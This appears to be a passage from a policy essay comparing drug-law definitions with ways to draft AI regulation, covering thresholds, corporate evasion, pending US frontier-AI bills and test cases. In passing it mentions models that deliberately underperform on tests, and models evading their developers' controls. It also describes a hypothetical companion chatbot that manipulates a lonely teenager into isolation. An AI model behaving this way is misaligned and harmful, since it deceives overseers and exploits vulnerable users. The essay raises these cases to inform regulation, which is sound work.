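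The government wanted to end the open sale of these drugs and the "cat and mouse" game of bans and new variants. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the Act had largely ended open sales. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs, and use fell considerably among adults, with most of the fall among those aged 16 to 24. The Act may not have caused all of this change, since police and local officials had already closed many shops, and a nationwide ban leaves no comparison group. Street dealers took over much of the trade. Use in prisons continued or increased, and deaths related to the drugs fell in England and Wales but rose in Scotland.

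New substances kept appearing after the 2016 Act, although the evidence came from a small number of samples. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by a group critical of the Act, treated this as one of several failures that experts had predicted. The Home Office suggested that sellers still had a reason to invent drugs, because a new drug could avoid the Misuse of Drugs Act's heavier penalties even if the 2016 Act covered it. Sellers also design drugs to avoid other countries' laws. So the new substances don't establish that a definition by effect is easy to evade, since sellers may have been evading the older law's lists.

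### Proving an effect in court

A British forensic laboratory must match the seized substance to a reference sample, and prosecutors need test results and expert statements to prove that it is psychoactive. If nobody has tested the substance, the police must decide whether to commission the tests. The Act covers a new drug from its first sale, but it may be some time before prosecutors can prove that the drug is psychoactive.

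Some defendants argued that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was an exempt medicine. Others argued that it wasn't psychoactive in the Act's sense, or that the government's laboratory tests didn't prove the effect of synthetic cannabinoids. The courts rejected all three arguments, but the Court of Appeal didn't settle whether nitrous oxide was psychoactive until 2018, two years after the Act took effect. In the medicine cases, it held that doctors' use of the gas didn't make these canisters medicines, because the manufacturer hadn't made them for medical use and the sellers meant to supply them purely for recreation.

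American prosecutors had more trouble with a 1986 law on unlisted drugs, which requires them to prove that a substance resembles a banned one in both structure and effect. According to GAO, scientists can't ethically test these drugs on people, so each side's experts have to extrapolate. In one set of three cases, the same substance met the definition twice and failed it once. Some prosecutors avoided the law when they could. The class ban ended this dispute because prosecutors no longer had to prove effect, but civil rights groups objected that a defendant could then go to prison over a harmless substance.

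A capability criterion for AI is closer to the British definition, so it should have few easy workarounds but be open to disputes about proof. The British practice of reusing one set of test results and expert statements for each substance would help with those disputes. An AI regulator could publish a single reasoned finding for each model, which courts could rely on unless someone produced new evidence.

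### Legal and corporate routes around AI rules

The five steps can also reveal technical changes, such as redesigned chips, distillation or models that underperform on tests. But a company can sometimes escape an AI rule by changing only its contracts, accounts or corporate structure.

| Move | Type of rule it defeats | Type of rule that withstands it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaiming a purpose | a list of uses that depends on the provider's stated intention | a capability criterion, or a ban on foreseeable outcomes |
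| Splitting a product between companies | a rule whose conditions must all apply to one company | a rule that follows the model |
| Staying under a revenue limit | a threshold based on company size | a threshold based on the model |
| Moving abroad | a rule tied to where the developer is | a rule tied to where people buy or use the model |

Disclaiming a purpose is the easiest of these moves, and it gets around the EU's high-risk list because the list depends on the provider's stated intention. Drug sellers used to do much the same by printing "not for human consumption" on the packet. Under the British Act, liability instead depends on whether the seller knew that people were likely to take the substance for its effects, or was reckless about it. The EU's new bans on sexual deepfakes similarly cover "reasonably foreseeable" outcomes as well as intended ones. For the high-risk list, a drafter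 could make the provider responsible once it knows that many customers are using the product for a listed purpose.

Companies can avoid a rule by splitting a product between them so that no single company meets all the rule's conditions. SB 53's heavier duties, for example, apply only to a developer with both a frontier model and revenue above $500 million. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't escape these duties by moving its sales team into a subsidiary. But suppose a laboratory earns $300 million a year by licensing its model to an independent company, which sells access for $2 billion. The laboratory is below the limit and the seller hasn't trained a model, so neither has the heavier duties. Few successful laboratories would give up that much income to avoid publishing a safety framework, though more might consider it if the law could block a release.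 Counting all revenue from the model, whoever receives it, would close this gap.

Mostly, the companies tempted to evade a revenue limit are those already close to it. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer heading for $502 million could delay a few sales until January at almost no cost, while one heading for $900 million would have to turn away customers. Averaging revenue over three years would make short delays much less useful. If the threshold were based on research spending instead, a company near it might relabel some research as customer service.

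Developers can escape both harm lists and capability criteria by moving abroad if the rules apply only to developers based in the country. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, so a company that moves its head office from Paris to Dubai is still covered unless it also gives up its European customers. Losing those customers would be a substantial cost, so a market-based rule is effective at protecting people from the products they use. It is less effective against cyberattacks or biological weapons, because an attacker can use the model in a country that has no such rule.

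Better drafting can't close that gap, so governments have to persuade one another to adopt similar rules. American officials pressed China to ban fentanyl's variants as a class, and US seizures of fentanyl and its variants arriving from China fell from 352 in fiscal year 2018 to 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. GAO found that seizures of these drugs arriving from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period.

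## Combining lists and criteria in one law

One statute can combine several kinds of rule, but each needs its own trigger, because a company that gets around one rule is less likely to get around a second that depends on different facts. A developer that trains a model with slightly less compute to stay under a threshold barely changes its annual spending, and neither figure affects whether an app undresses people in photographs. If every rule relies on the same definition of a frontier model, none of them applies to a model outside that definition.

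### Giving each part its own form

A combined law could divide the work roughly like this:

| Part of the law | Form | Who decides | How it stays current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | enumerated list | legislature | amendments, with published examples in between |
| Models that need testing | low compute threshold, plus a power to call in others | legislature sets the first figure, regulator adjusts it | yearly review, up or down |
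| Companies with heavier duties | spending on AI development | legislature | adjustment for inflation |
| Capabilities that require safeguards or a delay | short list with published levels | regulator, with outside experts | revision after new tests or incidents |
| Emergencies | catch-all clause | senior official, then a court or second agency | every order expires |

Legislators should write the list of forbidden uses themselves, because it is a judgment about how people may treat one another and violations carry heavy fines. They can also decide that a model's ability to help with a biological weapon justifies delaying its release, but they are badly placed to set specific capability levels, such as the pass mark on a virology test.

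*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies and national laboratories agree on a scale of AI hazard levels, with safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would publish it within six months. It is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and on the biosafety levels for laboratories. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), also asks the government to set binding standards instead of leaving them to companies. Either proposal would fill a gap in SB 53, which lets each developer choose its own thresholds. But biosafety levels are based on decades of work with particular organisms, and AI regulators have no such record, so their first levels will be rough and should be easy to change.

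Suppose a start-up trains a coding model with 2 × 10^25 operations under a law whose testing threshold is 10^25. It notifies the regulator and runs a day of automated tests. The model scores below the published level for cyberattacks, so the start-up can sell it with no further duties. Six months later, researchers show that the same model can break into hospital networks when it has better tools. The regulator calls the model in for a retest, and it scores above the level. The start-up now has to add safeguards, and if it refuses, an official can suspend sales for a few weeks while a court reviews the evidence. The compute threshold was crude, but it did little harm because it was used only to select models for the first test.

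### The four federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three congressional bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

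| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | none |
| Models covered | above 10^26 operations (July text) | "advanced" models | frontier models | frontier models |
| Who tests | licensed private verifiers | private verifiers | government evaluators inside the company | private evaluators registered with Commerce |
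| Main consequence | published safety plans, audits, emergency orders | approval before release | government safety standards, liability, power to block | power to block for listed, imminent risks |
| Stronger state laws | survive (November version) | survive | survive | some overridden |

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes each tier's duties. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious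 incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and very large ones must hire a licensed verifier with continuous access to their records.

The July text copies most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but fixes two of its gaps. It adds "cyber weapon" to the weapons that a model might help someone build, so the definition now covers attacks in which a criminal directs every step. It also counts stolen model weights as an incident even if nobody has been hurt. A third gap remains because the harm must come from a "single incident". FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, didn't include this requirement. The FRONTIER Act restored it, so a model that stole a little from each of hundreds of companies might again fall outside the definition.

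### Who may move the threshold

Under the July text, a new under secretary of commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The same provision requires the under secretary to set the threshold where it best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls to a thirty-sixth in the two years between the bill's reviews, and the under secretary couldn't lower the threshold to match. A drafter can fix this by replacing "increase" with "adjust", and perhaps by requiring a longer notice period for reductions.

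The emergency power depends on the same threshold. The commerce secretary could suspend a "frontier model" that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but not a more dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The bill makes this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A developer below the threshold wouldn't have that protection, so the government could presumably still send it an export letter like the one Anthropic received.

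The text also has a clear drafting mistake. Its definitions are in numbered paragraphs, but the power to change the thresholds refers to "subsections" (l), (o) and (v), which don't exist. A court would probably read these as the 12th, 15th and 22nd definitions, but it would be safer to correct the references before anyone has a financial stake in their meaning.

The MONITOR Act, listed by Targeted News Service among the December 3 releases, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In a licensing law, the definition of "advanced" determines who needs permission to release a model, so the power to change it matters more than in a reporting law. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes" but gives no threshold. Committee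 members should ask early what the threshold will be and who can change it.

### Who tests, and when the rules start

MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "freezing" perfect rules won't work because the technology changes faster than law. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world results. But competition could also reward the most lenient verifier. To prevent this, the July text includes conflict-of-interest rules and revokes a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix.

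The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses a different framework, argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing market built from scratch. But it warns that a requirement to test before release can be enforced only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the capacity to test. If CAISI can test two models at a time and six arrive, either four companies wait or officials approve some models without full testing.

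*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill defines the new under secretary's post without authorizing money or hiring for it, yet calls for major regulations within 180 days. A law that gives a regulator discretion over levels and thresholds has to fund staff who can exercise that discretion.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in substance. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill's biggest problem to be that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held over that period, the tasks that models can complete would become 32 times as long. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately,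 so this catch-all would be the main part of the law in effect during the delay.

### Anthropic's closed list

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill that Politico published in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. If that summary is complete, the government couldn't block a model for helping someone make a nerve agent, because chemical weapons aren't on the list.

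*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that officials would have to prove the danger to a court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That seems right, given that the commerce secretary needed only a letter to stop two models in June. The company he stopped was Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in a stricter standard but also a fair complaint about how low the standard was. The draft mistakenly uses a closed list for the emergency power, which is the part of the law that most needs to cover dangers nobody has named.

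The July version of FRONTIER would have blocked states from imposing their own duties, including SB 53's, in the areas it covered, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework proposed by then but harmful on balance because it would override state laws. Overriding state laws is especially risky when the federal threshold can only go up, because no state could cover the models that Congress missed.

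Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will soon need to reintroduce all of these. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November, but that it isn't yet clear what form AI legislation will take and states may move faster.

### Whether a 10^25 threshold would reach start-ups

Anthropic has asked for a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks objects that this would cover start-ups, and he is probably right that it would. About 5,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example can perform 10^25 operations in 60 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

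Covering a start-up needn't burden it much. Under FRONTIER's tiers, a company with $20 million in revenue would report on its models and incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework, an audit or a verifier. A start-up that sells in Europe already has to check its training compute against the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 would also leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026.

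That reply works less well for penalties and licenses. FRONTIER's July text sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting and verification duties, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. OpenAI could pay such fines for a while, but a start-up could not. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, waiting three months for approval might use up a start-up's money. A lower threshold therefore makes sense for notification and quick tests, with fines scaled to company size, but much less sense for approval before release.

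Sacks's objection is strongest for companies that only adapt someone else's model. FRONTIER's definition counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. If a start-up spends $10,000 fine-tuning an open model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a version of that definition with a 10^25 threshold could cover the result. The law could avoid this by giving the start-up duties only for what it changed, unless its own training used a substantial share of the original compute or removed the safeguards.

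### How long each rule takes to change

| Rule | Time to change | Notice | Chance to object first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's prohibited list | about 11 months from scandal to ban, with a bill already under way | final text published over four months ahead | through Parliament and national governments |
| SB 53's definitions | yearly recommendation, then a new statute | public bill | legislative hearings |
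| Select Agent list | review at least every two years, then a regulation | public rule | usually, through written comments |
| Multilateral control lists | four years to correct the intrusion software entry | agreed text, then national rules | mostly when each country writes its own rule |
| Export order to one company | hours | a letter to that company | none |

California's ordinary statutes take effect the January after they pass, so a change that officials recommend in their first report, due at the start of 2027, would normally apply in 2028. The multilateral lists are slowest to change because many governments must agree and each must then change its own law.

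Part of the delay is useful because it gives people time to prepare and object, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes and no hearing in June. European companies could use the four months before the deepfake bans applied to add safeguards. Security researchers rightly objected to the American spyware rule, and without a comment period, BIS would have learned of the problem they raised from companies that had already stopped reporting software flaws.

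A law can keep most of the speed of an immediate order and still give the developer a hearing by holding the hearing after the order is issued. Under FRONTIER's July text, a provisional emergency order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts at most 90 days, and can continue only with a new finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the government must justify the order, and can then go to court.

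The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would have fit within the first period, but the government would have had to claim that a jailbreak put more than 50 people or $1 billion at imminent risk. It would have struggled to support that claim with the evidence Anthropic published, though it might have had better evidence to present at a hearing.

A later hearing works for hosted models, because the developer can switch them off and on again, but not for downloadable models, which nobody can recall. For open releases, the law should require developers to notify the regulator a few weeks before release, so that any order comes before the model is public. The developer would lose a little time but would get its hearing while the outcome could still change.

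### Six cases

A drafter can check a combined law by testing each part against awkward examples. Five of the six below are types of product. The last comes from the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), in which the companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies plan to switch to them by mid-2027. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" upgrades after disclosures from the two companies.

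The catch-all in this table is the American one for exports, including the power to send a company a letter.

| Case | EU's prohibited list | SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 | Export catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tool that undresses people | Covered: named since December 2 | Missed: not a catastrophic risk | Missed: no hacking skill | Missed: no weapons or military use |
| Hiring tool | Missed, unless it infers emotions | Missed: not a catastrophic risk | Missed: no hacking skill | Missed: no weapons or military use |
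| Companion chatbot | Unclear: needs manipulation or exploitation, and significant harm | Missed: harm comes one user at a time | Missed: companionship isn't hacking | Missed: no weapons or military use |
| Small distilled model with strong cyber skills | Missed: no listed use | Missed: below 10^26 | Unclear: may be open, or not "state-of-the-art" | Unclear: depends on the user and on whether the model is public |
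| Specialized biology model | Missed: no listed use | Missed: too narrow, and probably too little compute | Missed: order measures only cyber skill | Covered if the exporter knows of a weapons use |
| Model that finds weaknesses in deployed cryptography | Missed: no listed use | Unclear: a person might carry out the attack | Unclear: the secret test may not include mathematics | Unclear: a letter could restrict the model but not a published method |

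Only two of the 24 boxes are marked "covered", and one of those depends on what the exporter knows. So few are covered partly because the four rules have different purposes. The hiring tool, for example, falls under the EU's separate high-risk list, whose duties will apply from December 2027.

A new list entry would help with companion chatbots. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely fifteen-year-old that it will suffer if he logs off, and he gradually stops seeing his friends. The EU's entries on manipulation and on exploiting people's age both seem relevant, but a regulator would have to prove significant harm and that the chatbot caused it. A narrower entry could forbid companion products from discouraging a minor who tries to end a conversation. Like the ban on emotion recognition at work, this entry would require no proof of harm, and an inspector could check compliance in an afternoon.

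To cover the small cyber model, the regulator needs the power to call in models below the threshold. It will use that power only if it has a reason to look, so it should watch benchmark results and accept reports from outside researchers. If a model can be downloaded, even a quick call-in may come too late to do more than warn the people the model could harm.

### A separate trigger for biology models

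A specialized biology model can fall outside SB 53 for two reasons. Its training may use far fewer than 10^26 operations, and a model trained only on genetic sequences isn't a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data and suit a wide range of tasks. FRONTIER's July text defines the term the same way.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) was a bill meant to include such models. It covered models that were either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber capabilities, but only if they used more than 10^26 operations. The second category would therefore have covered hardly any biology models. Executive Order 14110 handled this better in 2023 by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

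A combined law could use a low threshold of that kind to decide which biology models get an initial test. The test would then have to distinguish a model that predicts how a harmless enzyme folds from one that can make a virus more contagious. Otherwise, the law would cover many university projects with no connection to weapons. The export catch-all doesn't help much here, because a laboratory that publishes its model openly usually knows nothing about a user who intends harm.

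### When the danger is a discovery

The cryptography case is difficult because once a model has found a way to break a cipher, a person with the written method might use it without any AI. Restricting the model then prevents further discoveries but doesn't stop people from using the first one. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may well find them too, and keeping the methods secret probably only gives people time to replace the affected systems.

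SB 53 doesn't clearly cover a general-purpose model that could help break a cipher. The break could easily cause more than $1 billion in losses, but the law's cyberattack entry requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. Executive Order 14409 gives the assessment to the NSA, which knows more about codebreaking than almost anyone, but outsiders can't tell whether its benchmark includes new mathematics. The ordinary export list has an entry for systems "designed or modified" to break encryption, but a general-purpose model that turned out to be good at mathematics probably wasn't designed for that.

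FRONTIER's July text comes closer. It covers help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, and it requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model. But company lawyers could still spend weeks disputing whether a mathematical proof counts as a weapon.

A combined law should therefore require developers to report certain results, whatever model produced them. If a developer learns that its AI has found a practical way to defeat security that many people rely on, the law could require a confidential report to a named agency within, say, 72 hours. The agency would have to warn those who maintain the affected systems, because an intelligence service might otherwise keep the weakness for its own use. Anthropic and OpenAI went to the government without such a law, but a company that was short of money or had found a flaw in a competitor's product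 might not do so.
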